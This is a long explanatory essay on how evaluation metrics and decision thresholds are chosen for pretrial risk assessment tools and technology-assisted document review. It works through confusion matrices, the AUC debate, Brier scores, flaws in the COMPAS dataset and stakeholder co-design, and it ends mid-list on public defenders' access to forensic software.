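# Choosing Evaluation Metrics and Thresholds with Stakeholders in Legal AI and Pretrial Risk Assessment

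## Legal AI tools, thresholds and the errors they make

Courts and law firms in the United States use software to sort people and documents into groups that judges and lawyers then treat differently. Two kinds of this software have been tested for years. A *pretrial risk assessment* estimates the chance that a defendant released before trial will miss court or face a new arrest. *Technology-assisted review*, or TAR, finds the documents that a party to a lawsuit must hand over to the other side. Both typically give each person or document a score. Someone has to choose a cutoff, called the *threshold*, and the tool flags every person or document that scores at or above it.

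With real data, every threshold produces mistakes. A low threshold flags many people who would cause no trouble, and a high one misses people who would. The choice therefore matters to people besides the engineers who build the tool. A *stakeholder* here is anyone who uses the tool, answers for its results or is affected by them, such as a judge, a public defender, a defendant or the victim of a crime.

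### What a pretrial risk assessment does

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home before trial and on what conditions. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of pretrial scoring in Multnomah County, Oregon, reports that over 10 million people are booked into American jails each year and that most of them must appear in court within 24 to 36 hours. Judges weigh similar records quite differently, even within one courthouse. A risk assessment gives them a common starting point. Staff look up a fixed list of facts about the defendant, convert them to points, and check what earlier defendants with similar totals went on to do.

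The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 cases. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the official guide, lists its nine inputs: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The PSA produces three scores, for missing court, for a new arrest and for a new violent arrest, and each is calculated from a different subset of these inputs.

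A hypothetical 21-year-old has a nonviolent charge, another charge pending, one missed court date last year and no convictions. On the PSA's new-arrest scale, this defendant gets 2 points for being 22 or younger, 3 for the pending charge and 1 for the missed date. The total, 6 out of a possible 13, converts to Group 4 on a scale of 1 to 6. The missed-court scale gives 1 point for the pending charge and 2 for the missed date, which also converts to Group 4. For violence, the PSA gives only a yes-or-no flag, which requires at least 4 out of 7 points. This defendant has 1 point and is not flagged.

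The group number describes what happened to other people with similar records. Lovins and Magnuson followed 7,077 people until their cases ended. They found new arrests among 7.5 percent of Group 1 and 32.4 percent of Group 6, the highest-risk group, so about two thirds of Group 6 had no new arrest.

Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) point out in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, a validation study from New Mexico, that each jurisdiction draws up its own matrix to match scores to release conditions, so the same score can bring different conditions in different courts. Judges in Multnomah County do not use the scores to decide on detention. The county uses them to set how closely it monitors people whom the judge releases, from no contact up to a weekly phone call and perhaps one visit a month. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, a primer for judges and lawyers, Desmarais and Lowder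 (2019) allow courts to consider detention when no release condition can manage the risk, but hold that a score should never lead to jail without a hearing at which the state carries a higher burden of proof.

Pretrial risk assessment instruments are common but contested. *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, an undated count, found that 11 entire states and 178 counties elsewhere used one of the main national instruments. In 2018, more than 120 civil rights organizations declared that courts should not use these instruments in pretrial decisions, whatever the threshold.

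### What technology-assisted review does

In American civil litigation, each side can make the other produce evidence before trial, a procedure called discovery. This evidence can greatly affect a case's outcome. For example, internal documents and emails from the energy company Enron, obtained through discovery, confirmed the shareholders' claims of fraud and led to a $7.2 billion settlement fund (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022, *An Uncommon Task*).

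Lawyers traditionally read each document to decide whether it was *responsive*, meaning covered by the other side's request, but this is difficult now that a large company's files total petabytes. Document review "remains the single most expensive part of discovery," according to WilmerHale's *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (2026).

Technology-assisted review (TAR) reduces the number of documents lawyers have to read. Lawyers who know the case mark a smaller set as responsive or not, and a learning algorithm finds the words, phrases and metadata that distinguish the two groups and applies the pattern to the remaining documents. Newer systems keep learning as the lawyers work and show them the documents most likely to be responsive first, so the threshold becomes a decision about when to stop reading. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second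 Edition* (2023) describes an antitrust case in which a court-appointed special master told some defendants to continue at least until only 10 percent of the documents coming up were relevant.

Judges accepted the method quickly. A court first approved it in a published opinion in 2012, in a case with more than three million documents to search, and remarked that the federal rules "do not require perfection." A 2025 tutorial at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL) ranked the use of TAR in litigation, internal investigations and public-records requests as the largest and best-established application of AI in law. Current versions combine human review with large language models and older learning methods.

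### Counting the errors

Under the decision rule in *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), a tool flags person x if r(x) ≥ λ, where r(x) is the person's score and λ is the threshold. Comparing these decisions with what later happened gives four possible results, which together form a *confusion matrix*. A *true positive* (TP) is a flagged case that has the predicted outcome, and a *false positive* (FP) is a flagged case that does not. A *false negative* (FN) is an unflagged case that has the outcome, and a *true negative* (TN) is an unflagged case that does not.

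Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and the police rearrest 100 of them before trial. The *base rate*, which is how common the outcome is in the group, is 10 percent. An invented tool had put each defendant in one of three bands:

| Band | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 450 | 475 |
| Medium | 45 | 360 | 405 |
| High | 30 | 90 | 120 |

The share of people with a new arrest rose with the tool's risk bands, from about 5 percent in the low band to 11 percent in the medium band and 25 percent in the high band. The court has to choose between a low threshold, which flags everyone in the medium and high bands, and a high threshold, which flags only the high band.

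| Measure | How to work it out | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | count | 75 | 30 |
| False positives | count | 450 | 90 |
| False negatives | count | 25 | 70 |
| True negatives | count | 450 | 810 |
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 75% | 30% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 14.3% | 25% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 50% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | recall ÷ false positive rate | 1.5 | 3 |
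| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ everyone | 52.5% | 84% |
| AUC | see below | 0.66 | 0.66 |

*Recall*, also called sensitivity in medicine or the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the tool flags. *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Raising the threshold improves precision but sharply lowers recall. The tool now flags 30 of the 100 people whom the police later rearrested, down from 75.

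The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags anyway. At the high threshold it is 10 percent, because the tool flags 90 of the 900 people who had no new arrest. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who were flagged by mistake, which is three in four (90 of 120). Precision is calculated from only those 120 flagged people. The *likelihood ratio* compares how often the tool flags people with and without the outcome. At the high threshold, it flags people with a later arrest three times as often as people without one.

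*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right. The high threshold seems far better than the low one by this measure, but a tool that flagged nobody would beat both, because it would be right about 900 people out of 1,000.

*AUC* stands for the area under the ROC curve, a graph that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. There is a simpler way to think about it. Pick at random one person with a later arrest and one without. AUC is the chance that the person with the arrest has the higher score, with ties counting as half. In the invented group, someone from the high band outranks 90 percent of the people without an arrest and ties with the other 10 percent, which comes to 0.95. The same sum for the medium band gives 0.70 and for the low band 0.25. Weighting each figure by the share of rearrested people in the band:

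0.30 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.66

Random guessing would get an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1. The invented tool is about as good as the real one in Oregon, where Lovins and Magnuson measured an AUC of 0.658 for new arrests and 0.633 for missed court dates. AUC doesn't change with the threshold, which is the basic objection to relying on it alone.

Base rates matter as much as thresholds. Among the 10,872 New Mexico felony cases that Severson and colleagues analyzed, about 20 percent had new criminal activity, 24 percent a missed court date and 6 percent new violent activity. If the invented tool's recall stays at 30 percent and its false positive rate at 10 percent, its precision rises from 25 to 43 percent at a base rate of 20 percent, and falls to 16 percent at a base rate of 6 percent. Flags for rare outcomes such as violence are mostly wrong. In Multnomah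 County, 10.1 percent of people with the PSA's violence flag had a new violent arrest, against 5.8 percent of everyone else. The flag's AUC was 0.524, and the county does not show the flag to judges.

### Who pays for each mistake

If a court jailed everyone the invented tool flagged at the low threshold, it would jail 450 people who would have had no new arrest if free, and 25 of the people it released would be arrested again. At the high threshold, those numbers would be 90 and 70. False positives harm defendants, while false negatives harm the victims, if any, of the crimes that led to the new arrests.

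False negatives are much easier to see than false positives. When a released defendant commits a crime, there is a police report and perhaps a news story. When a court jails someone who would have been no trouble, nobody finds out, because the person never gets the chance to show it. Severson and colleagues had to exclude people who stayed in custody throughout their cases from the sample, because those people had no time at liberty in which to succeed or fail. The harm of a false positive also depends on what the flag leads to. A needless month in jail is much worse for a defendant than the needless weekly phone call that a flag might lead to in Oregon.

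In document review, a false negative is a responsive document that the review misses. The litigant who requested it loses evidence and may never learn that it existed. A false positive is an irrelevant document that a lawyer for one side or the other reads at the client's expense. The Sedona Conference describes an airline antitrust case in which the defendant reported 85 percent recall and 58 percent precision, when the true figures were 97.4 and 16.7 percent. The production missed few responsive documents, but five of every six documents in it were irrelevant. The plaintiffs had to do the extra reading, and the court gave them more time because their 70 reviewing attorneys could not finish by the deadline.

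In Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems, by contrast, the plaintiff insisted on technology-assisted review (TAR) and then on higher recall. The defendant spent $600,000 on reviewing 322,000 documents, of which 3.3 percent were responsive. The review reached 85 percent recall, so it missed roughly one in seven responsive documents. The judge found that recall reasonable and ordered the plaintiff to pay the defendant's TAR costs.

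### Why the choice is partly one of policy

Moving from the low threshold to the high one spares 360 people a needless flag but misses 45 more rearrests, which is eight people spared for each additional rearrest missed. A court that prefers the high threshold is acting as if one missed rearrest were less than eight times as bad as one needless flag, and a court that prefers the low threshold is acting as if it were more. A court can make this judgment without ever discussing the number. More data on defendants would help estimate the 360 and the 45 more precisely, but would not show whether the trade-off is a good one.

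Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' central claim is that setting thresholds and choosing metrics are often "choices with policy implications," which developers should make with the relevant stakeholders. Every threshold implies a view of how serious the two kinds of error are relative to each other. Desmarais and Lowder had earlier made a similar point about labels. A tool can show that 20 percent of defendants with a given score missed court, but local stakeholders should decide whether that counts as low or high risk before the tool goes into use.

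The claim has limits, because how well a tool ranks people and how many errors it makes at each cutoff are questions of fact. A committee still has to decide which errors to count and how much weight to give each.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues offered two examples of how to do it. One is the TREC Legal Track of 2006 to 2011, studied by Delgado and colleagues, in which lawyers and computer scientists together chose the measures for document-review software. The other is a 2022 study by Stevenson and Mayson, who surveyed people on how the harm of jail compares with the harm of crime and used the answers to reason about when detention could be justified.

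Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues describe the usual sequence in risk assessment as picking a model by its AUC and then fitting thresholds to it. Taking the policy part seriously means starting much earlier, with who takes part, since prosecutors and former detainees will worry about different mistakes. The participants then have to define the outcome, because nobody can count false positives until it is clear whether the tool predicts an arrest, a conviction or a missed hearing. Next they choose the metric, and then they have to describe the harms of each kind of error in comparable terms before they have a basis for setting a threshold. Once the tool is in use, someone has to keep checking it, because base rates drift and judges may not use the scores as the designers expected.

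## What benchmark scores leave out

Before anyone chooses a threshold, developers usually compare several models on a *benchmark*, a fixed test on which anyone can score a system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts: a learning problem, which defines what the model has to predict; a dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation; a metric; and a public leaderboard that ranks the models. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to tell which digit from 0 to 9 appears in a small image of handwriting, and the metric is accuracy. The best methods now get about 99.87 percent of the digits right, so researchers regard MNIST as solved.

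Benchmarking grew out of a funding problem. In 1966, researchers funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. The field kept making promises on this scale and missing them, and DARPA needed to tell whether its grantees were making progress. In the late 1980s, it adopted the *Common Task Framework*, in which all competitors work on the same narrow problem with the same training data and, as Delgado and colleagues describe it, an impartial referee scores them.

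### What benchmarks do well

Two teams that have never met can compare their models on a benchmark, and neither can pick easy test cases for itself. Once the data exist, running another test takes almost no extra effort. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things such as frogs and trucks. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the standard complaints about benchmarks, including that they reward gaming and reproduce social biases, but still credits benchmarks with driving the field's progress.

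Hardt's main evidence is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, while the scores themselves do not. When researchers rebuilt the image benchmark ImageNet by following its original procedure, the models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. A benchmark is therefore much better evidence that one model beats another than that a model will be right 90 percent of the time on other data. But a judge who sees the label "high risk" needs to know how many people with that label the local police rearrest, and a model's rank on a benchmark does not provide that information.

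Even rankings become unreliable when the outcome is hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families since the children's birth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. When researchers repeatedly resampled the evaluation data, the winning model for grades changed more than half the time. The challenge still gave fairly impartial evidence that nobody could predict these outcomes well, and that simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complicated ones.

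### Benchmarking beside stakeholder-led evaluation

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) distinguishes evaluating a learning method from evaluating an application, which means assessing how a model will work among the people and systems around it. Benchmarks mostly evaluate learning methods, while stakeholder-led evaluation assesses applications and has stakeholders help choose the metrics and thresholds.

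A benchmark's curators choose its metric, and they may have done so years earlier for another purpose. Most researchers who use the benchmark had no part in designing it. In a stakeholder-led evaluation, the people who use the tool or are affected by its errors help choose the metric and can reject one that doesn't measure what they care about. Lawyers had this role in the TREC Legal Track, even though it was part of a conference built on benchmark methods.

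Benchmarks either use a metric that needs no threshold, such as AUC, or apply a default threshold, such as 0.5, to every model. But stakeholders have to agree on a threshold, or at least a range, because until they do, nobody can tell a public defender how many clients the tool will flag by mistake.

Accuracy gives the same weight to flagging someone who is not later arrested and failing to flag someone who is, regardless of who is harmed. A defender would probably want the first error to count more, and a victims' advocate the second. They can ask for separate counts of the two errors and debate how to weight them.

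Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark score as the starting point for a series of inferences. Inferring performance on similar new cases from the score requires test data that are independent of the model, fairly sampled and large enough. Inferring performance on other datasets, and then on the task in general, takes further evidence. Using the score to make decisions also requires a decision rule that reflects the real costs and benefits of acting, treats subgroups fairly and does not damage the wider system, and a leaderboard provides no evidence for any of these three conditions.

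A stakeholder-led evaluation can support a statement such as "at this threshold, in this county, the tool makes these errors, and these people found the trade-off acceptable." That is closer to what a court needs than a benchmark score is, but it provides little evidence about other counties. The evaluation is also slow, and the participants may have their own interests in the result. A sensible buyer would use benchmarks to rule out weak models with little effort and save the stakeholders' time for the rest.

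### The COMPAS data

The best-known benchmark in criminal justice comes from a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica into racial bias in the scores of COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the data cover people whom COMPAS scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and include their demographics, criminal records, time in custody and scores. Researchers on algorithmic fairness needed free data about real people, and this became perhaps the most widely used dataset in their field.

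In 2021, Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, argued that it should not be a general benchmark at all. (Two of them, Horowitz and Venkatasubramanian, later worked on *The Misuse of AUC* too, so the two critiques are not entirely independent.) They found measurement errors in every part of pretrial datasets:

- **The outcome.** Courts care about crime and flight, but the data record arrests and missed hearings. Arrests depend partly on where police patrol. People miss hearings because of work, transport or scheduling trouble, and few of them are on the run. Both gaps vary with race or class, so they do not average out.
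- **Race.** Officers record it inconsistently. COMPAS treats Hispanic as a race and has no category for Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders.
- **The inputs.** Past arrests reflect past policing. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, recalled that three prior arrests meant little for a Black man there, because police arrested Black men constantly for trivial things, but were a bad sign for a white man.
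- **The sample.** The data have no outcomes for anyone who stayed in jail.

The COMPAS data also follow people for two years and include arrests after the case had closed, which are no longer pretrial outcomes. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica, when processing the data, mistakenly applied its two-year cutoff date only to people with no new offense, and so kept too many people with one. This inflated the base rate and therefore the precision of any tool tested on these data, making the tool's flags look more reliable than they should.

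Clean data would not be enough either, because judges have to interpret a risk score and decide whether to follow it. One study that Bao and colleagues cite found that the predicted chance of rearrest for people labeled "high-risk" ranged from 10 to 42 percent across instruments. Judges can also ignore the recommendation. Some studies suggest that they do so more often for Black defendants than for white ones, though it is unclear whether this widens or narrows the racial gap in detention. A model that is fair on the dataset can therefore contribute to unfair detention decisions, and testing it on the dataset would not reveal this.

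Some of the mistakes occur because nobody involved knows how courts work. Bao and colleagues report that one of them, while reviewing for leading machine learning conferences, had several times seen papers treat a high-risk prediction as the desirable result for a defendant because "high risk" was the positive label in the data. Other papers count being granted bail as a good outcome, though many defendants cannot pay it and stay in jail.

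Researchers keep using the COMPAS dataset partly because reviewers expect it. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a paper on trade-offs between fairness criteria, acknowledges the concerns of Bao and colleagues but still reports COMPAS results so that readers can compare its method with an earlier one. It says this is only a technical comparison, which is a fair use. But each such paper gives later researchers another reason to use COMPAS. Bao and colleagues would prefer that methods papers use well-designed simulations and that researchers writing about courts work with criminal justice researchers.

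The case against drawing conclusions about courts from COMPAS is convincing, and it applies beyond benchmarks. The validation studies from Oregon and New Mexico used local data and real release decisions, but they have the same faults in the outcome and the sample. Involving stakeholders does not fix the data, although a defense lawyer who takes part may notice sooner what an arrest record leaves out.

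### The argument against AUC

In *The Misuse of AUC*, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues trace how AUC became the default metric. In the 1980s, scientists used it to summarize ROC curves and compared models with proper statistical tests. In the 1990s, machine learning researchers were unhappy with accuracy but often didn't know how serious each kind of error was, and AUC let them compare models without specifying this. As the metric spread, researchers stopped taking the same statistical care. The paper lists ten government risk tools whose developers or evaluators relied on AUC, six of them in criminal justice, including PATTERN, the federal prison tool.

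A higher AUC does not guarantee higher accuracy. Each row below shows ten people in order of score, lowest on the left. A plus marks someone who has the predicted outcome.

| Classifier | Lowest score to highest | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | − − − + + − − + + + | 0.84 | 60% |
| B | + − − − − + + + + − | 0.64 | 80% |
| C | − − − + − + − + + + | 0.88 | 80% |
| D | − − − − + + + + − + | 0.84 | 90% |

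With five pluses and five minuses there are 25 possible pairs. Classifier A ranks the plus above the minus in 21 of them, and 21 ÷ 25 = 0.84. Classifier B does so in only 16, or 0.64. B ranks one plus at the very bottom and one minus at the very top, and those two misplaced people account for all nine pairs it gets wrong. If we flag the five people on the right, however, A classifies six of the ten people correctly and B eight, because B's two misplaced people count as only two errors.

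This pair of classifiers shows less than it seems to, because A's 60 percent accuracy came from a bad cutoff. If A flags the top seven people instead, it catches every plus and makes two needless flags. If it flags only the top three, it makes no needless flags and misses two pluses. Either way, its accuracy is 80 percent. B's best result is one miss and one needless flag. A is therefore never the worse choice if its threshold is set sensibly. Someone who thinks misses are worse should use A with the low threshold, someone who thinks needless flags are worse should use A with the high one, and someone who thinks them equally bad can use either classifier.

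C and D are a better example, because each already has its most accurate threshold. D can flag the top six people and catch all five pluses with one needless flag, while C needs two needless flags to catch them all. C does better only at the top of the list, where it can flag three people without a needless flag but misses two pluses. D is therefore the better classifier unless a needless flag is more than twice as bad as a miss, in which case C is. C has the higher AUC however the two errors are weighed. This example of ten invented people shows that the choice of model, as well as the threshold, can depend on a value judgment.

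AUC and accuracy are only loosely connected. If all mistakes are equally likely, a classifier that classifies 90 percent of people correctly has an expected AUC of 0.90 when half of them have the predicted outcome, but only 0.50 when one in ten does. A classifier with an AUC of 0.65 could have an accuracy anywhere from about 65 to 80 percent. Criminal justice tools typically have AUCs between 0.6 and 0.75, where the connection is weakest.

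The area under a ROC curve also doesn't show how a tool performs at any particular threshold, which corresponds to a single point on the curve. Two tools can have the same area even though one performs better at low thresholds and the other at high ones. A county that will use only a high threshold therefore can't tell from the area alone which tool to buy.

AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a tool might label people below 0.3 low risk and those at 0.6 or above high risk. Three people who score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would then be low, medium and high risk. Halving every score gives them 0.1, 0.25 and 0.45, which moves the second person to low risk and the third to medium. The tool is now badly misleading, but its AUC is the same because the order hasn't changed.

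Similar AUCs across racial groups do not show that a tool is neutral, although agencies have cited them as evidence that it is. If a fault halved the scores of one group only, the AUC within each group would not change, but a shared threshold would flag far fewer people in the group with halved scores.

### The reply

In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues answered that "AUC is not the problem." They work on prediction in education and disclose that many of their own papers use AUC. They agree that developers often use the metric carelessly, but argue that most of the faults on the list would affect any metric used alone.

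Baker and colleagues are right that accuracy is a poor standard, so its disagreement with AUC is not the mark against AUC that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues take it to be. In the invented group of defendants, the tool that flags nobody had high accuracy, but its AUC is only 0.5 if it gives everybody the same score. Baker and colleagues also cite experiments in which accuracy and several other metrics changed a great deal as the outcome became rarer, while the same classifier's AUC stayed the same. That stability makes AUC useful for comparing results from places with different base rates.

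They are wrong to say that accuracy, unlike AUC, has no simple formula for its margin of error. Accuracy on a fixed set of independent test cases is a proportion, like a poll result, so the standard textbook formula for proportions applies.

Other metrics share some of AUC's faults, but not all of them. Accuracy is also a weak check on whether risk percentages are correct, because with a cutoff of 0.5 it does not change when a score of 0.9 drops to 0.7. But halving all the scores would usually change accuracy, though not AUC, since some people would fall below the cutoff. Recall and precision are always calculated at a particular threshold, so a reader can ask which one was used. AUC is not tied to a threshold, so that part of the original criticism still holds.

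Baker and colleagues have a better argument about choosing between models. Someone who has to pick one model from fifty needs a number to rank them by, and ROC curves that cross don't provide a ranking. Performance near the chosen threshold also matters, because populations change and a court may later move its threshold. They suggest *partial AUC*, the area under only the part of the curve that people might use. This is a good suggestion, but in making it they concede most of what their opponents wanted, because someone must first choose which part of the curve to measure.

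The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *The Misuse of AUC* concludes by asking for the right metrics for the task, which "may or may not include AUC," though Baker and colleagues read it as a call to abandon AUC. Both papers recommend using several metrics. They also both discuss a dropout-warning system in Wisconsin schools that predicted individual outcomes well but had no effect on graduation rates. Baker and colleagues correctly reply that no choice of metric would have fixed that, but the case is still a good reason not to accept a high score as proof that a tool helps anyone.

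AUC is a reasonable first test of whether a model can rank people by risk at all, but it cannot justify a threshold or show that a stated risk of 20 percent is correct. Equal AUC values across racial groups also do not establish equal treatment.

### Matching the metric to the decision

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) can help identify which jobs AUC suits. It sorts metrics by two questions about the decision. The first is whether each case is decided independently or the cases compete for a limited number of places. The second is whether the evaluators already know the threshold, or the number of places, when they choose the model.

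| | Each case stands alone | Cases compete for places |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold or number of places known** | Net benefit; accuracy only if both errors are equally bad | Precision or recall among the top K cases |
| **Threshold or number of places uncertain** | Brier score or log loss, preferably over a plausible range | AUC, or the area under the precision-recall curve |

*Net benefit* counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by how bad they are. The threshold determines that weight. Accuracy is the special case in which false positives and false negatives are equally bad, which Flores and colleagues consider rare in practice. In criminal sentencing, using accuracy would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

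The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a tool gives someone a 20 percent risk of rearrest, the squared gap is 0.04 if the person is not rearrested and 0.64 if they are. If two equally large groups have true risks of 20 and 80 percent, a tool that predicts those risks correctly has a Brier score of 0.16. Halving its predictions to 10 and 40 percent worsens the score to 0.245 but leaves the AUC unchanged.

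The Brier score also suits an evaluator who does not yet know the threshold. It is proportional to a model's average weighted error across all possible weightings of misses and needless flags, from counting only misses to counting only needless flags. *Log loss*, a related score, gives more influence to the extreme weightings and so penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

Medical statisticians had objected that no doctor would consider most of those weightings. Flores and colleagues answer with a version of the Brier score that averages only over a range the evaluator considers plausible. To compute it, the evaluator raises predictions below the range to its lower end and lowers those above the range to its upper end, then takes the squared gaps between these adjusted predictions and the outcomes. The evaluator then subtracts the penalty that even perfect predictions would incur after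 the same adjustment and divides by the width of the range. How far a prediction falls outside the range therefore has no effect on the score.

One test case was breast cancer prevention, where experts disagree about whether a woman should consider the drug tamoxifen at a cancer risk of 1.66, 2 or 3 percent. A model tuned to work near 2 percent did poorly on the usual measures. Its AUC was 0.591, against 0.606 for the best rival, and its ordinary Brier score was 0.0415, against 0.0263. But for thresholds between 1.66 and 3 percent, it had the lowest error of the four models, about 18 percent below the others. Anyone choosing by AUC or the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model that was best for this decision.

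Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, appearing in more than half the papers on yes-or-no classifiers. AUC was the most common at the third, a health conference. Fewer than 15 percent used a Brier score or log loss, yet Flores and colleagues think those two scores suit most real decisions, because each case is usually decided independently and the right threshold is uncertain.

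For pretrial release, a Brier score over a plausible range of thresholds is a better guide than AUC, because one defendant's release should not depend on who else is in court that morning, and people disagree about the threshold. A pretrial office may instead want to give its highest-risk clients extra supervision but have a limited number of places. If it knows it has 50, it should look at precision among the top 50. If the number depends on next year's budget, AUC is the right choice, because only the order of the clients matters. A law firm that can read 20,000 documents also has a fixed limit, and would look at recall among the top 20,000.

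AUC is a problematic measure when each decision is made independently of the others. The statistician David Hand showed that, in this setting, AUC averages a model's performance over different weightings of false positives and false negatives, and that the model's own scores determine how much each weighting counts. Two models tested on the same data may therefore be evaluated by different standards, neither of which judges or defendants helped choose.

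Brier scores need probabilities, but the Public Safety Assessment produces groups from 1 to 6, so an evaluator would first have to convert each group into a rate of rearrest. The scheme also assumes that the base rate stays the same between testing and use. It counts every missed case as equally harmful, though assault does much more harm than shoplifting.

Someone also has to set the plausible range of thresholds. Flores and colleagues leave this to clinicians, who can rule out thresholds so low that treatment would do more harm than good, or so high that no patient would want to wait for that much certainty. Pretrial detention has no obvious equivalent to the clinician. The two errors harm different people, so neither defendants nor possible victims can set the range for both groups.

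## Choosing who takes part and what the tool should predict

A county that wants both defendants and possible victims to accept its threshold has to involve both groups. In *co-design*, stakeholders and technical staff make design or evaluation decisions together. This goes further than consultation, in which the staff listen to stakeholders and then decide alone. The first two steps are to choose the participants and the event that the tool should predict.

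### Who belongs in the group

At least seven kinds of people have a claim to take part in evaluating a pretrial tool.

| Participant | What they know | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | What the law lets them consider, and how they would use a score | Decisions they can defend if a released defendant commits a crime |
| Prosecutors | How serious the charges are, and what witnesses fear | Convictions, and defendants who come to court |
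| Public defenders | What lies behind an arrest record, and why clients miss court | Release for their clients |
| Pretrial officers | How staff score people, and what help the county can offer | A workload they can manage |
| Defendants and former detainees | What a week in jail does to a job or a family | Freedom before trial |
| Crime victims | What a crime does to its victim | Safety, often from one particular person |
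| Residents | How the police patrol their streets | Safe streets, and neighbors who are at home and working |

Nobody on this list is neutral, including judges. They have to take part because they can ignore a tool they don't trust. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* notes that courtroom skepticism about what a tool captures often leads to overrides. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), which draws on interviews in four large criminal courts, found that judges also work under competing institutional pressures. A score can lend legitimacy to a difficult decision, so a judge may like a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

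Residents may accept more risk than officials expect. *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making* (Gouldin, 2020) cites legal scholar Sean Hill's suggestion that a Black community might tolerate higher risk thresholds, because releasing more people also returns parents, caregivers and wages to the community. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Robinson and Koepke, 2019) says policymakers should hear directly from accused people, including some who were never detained, and from their families, crime victims and leaders in the neighborhoods with the most arrests. It adds that accused people and victims are often the same people.

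Deciding whom to leave out is harder. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, the 2018 coalition statement against these tools, would exclude from the selection any groups with a stake in more detention or higher bail. Excluding companies that sell bail bonds makes sense. Whether to exclude prosecutors is less clear. They ask for detention as part of their job, but the same statement gives them a seat on a community oversight board.

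Recruitment shapes the result even when organizers are careful. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) invited about 45 people to a one-day workshop in the UK, mostly through the networks of a police program on racial disparities. Thirty came: 15 from the police, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. One participant remarked that young people were missing. Some community representatives needed encouragement to speak because they lacked technical knowledge, while many of the police officers knew about as little but needed less encouragement. The organizers balanced the groups, reshuffled them at midday and helped quieter people join in. A county that just puts one former detainee at a table of officials will probably hear mostly from the officials.

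### How participants understand scores and error rates

Professionals who deal with risk every day do not agree on what a risk number means. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* (Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye, 2025) surveyed 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defense attorneys across the United States to compare how they perceive risk and how they use it in release decisions. Each read an invented case with a randomly assigned risk estimate, either a single figure of 30, 40 or 50 percent or a range of 30 to 50 percent. An earlier account of the project, *URSP Student Ashley Rodriguez Examines the Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk* (Rodriguez, 2022), describes eight case descriptions that varied the score and whether the charge was violent.

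Showing a range in place of a single number did not change the participants' decisions. They either interpreted the number subjectively or made up their own criteria for risk. This is a problem for co-design, because a judge and a defender could agree to call 40 percent "high risk" and still disagree about what should happen to the defendant. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend more training in interpreting the scores. Training can teach participants what 40 percent means, but not whether it is too high for release. A facilitator could instead ask each participant, before any discussion, to write down the risk at which they would release someone without conditions, order supervision or hold a detention hearing. The survey was limited because the researchers recruited through public contact details and professional associations, and the sample had no places for defendants or victims.

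Public defenders often can't examine a tool well enough to argue about it. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 13 public defenders and four technical or legal specialists who help them. The subject was forensic software, such as facial recognition, gunshot detection and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. These systems help to identify or convict suspects, while pretrial tools predict behavior, but much of what the defenders needed applies to both:

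- **Access.** Companies often refused to disclose their code, calling it a trade secret. One interviewee had seen confidentiality agreements that, read strictly, would have stopped an expert who found a fault from telling the court without the company's consent.
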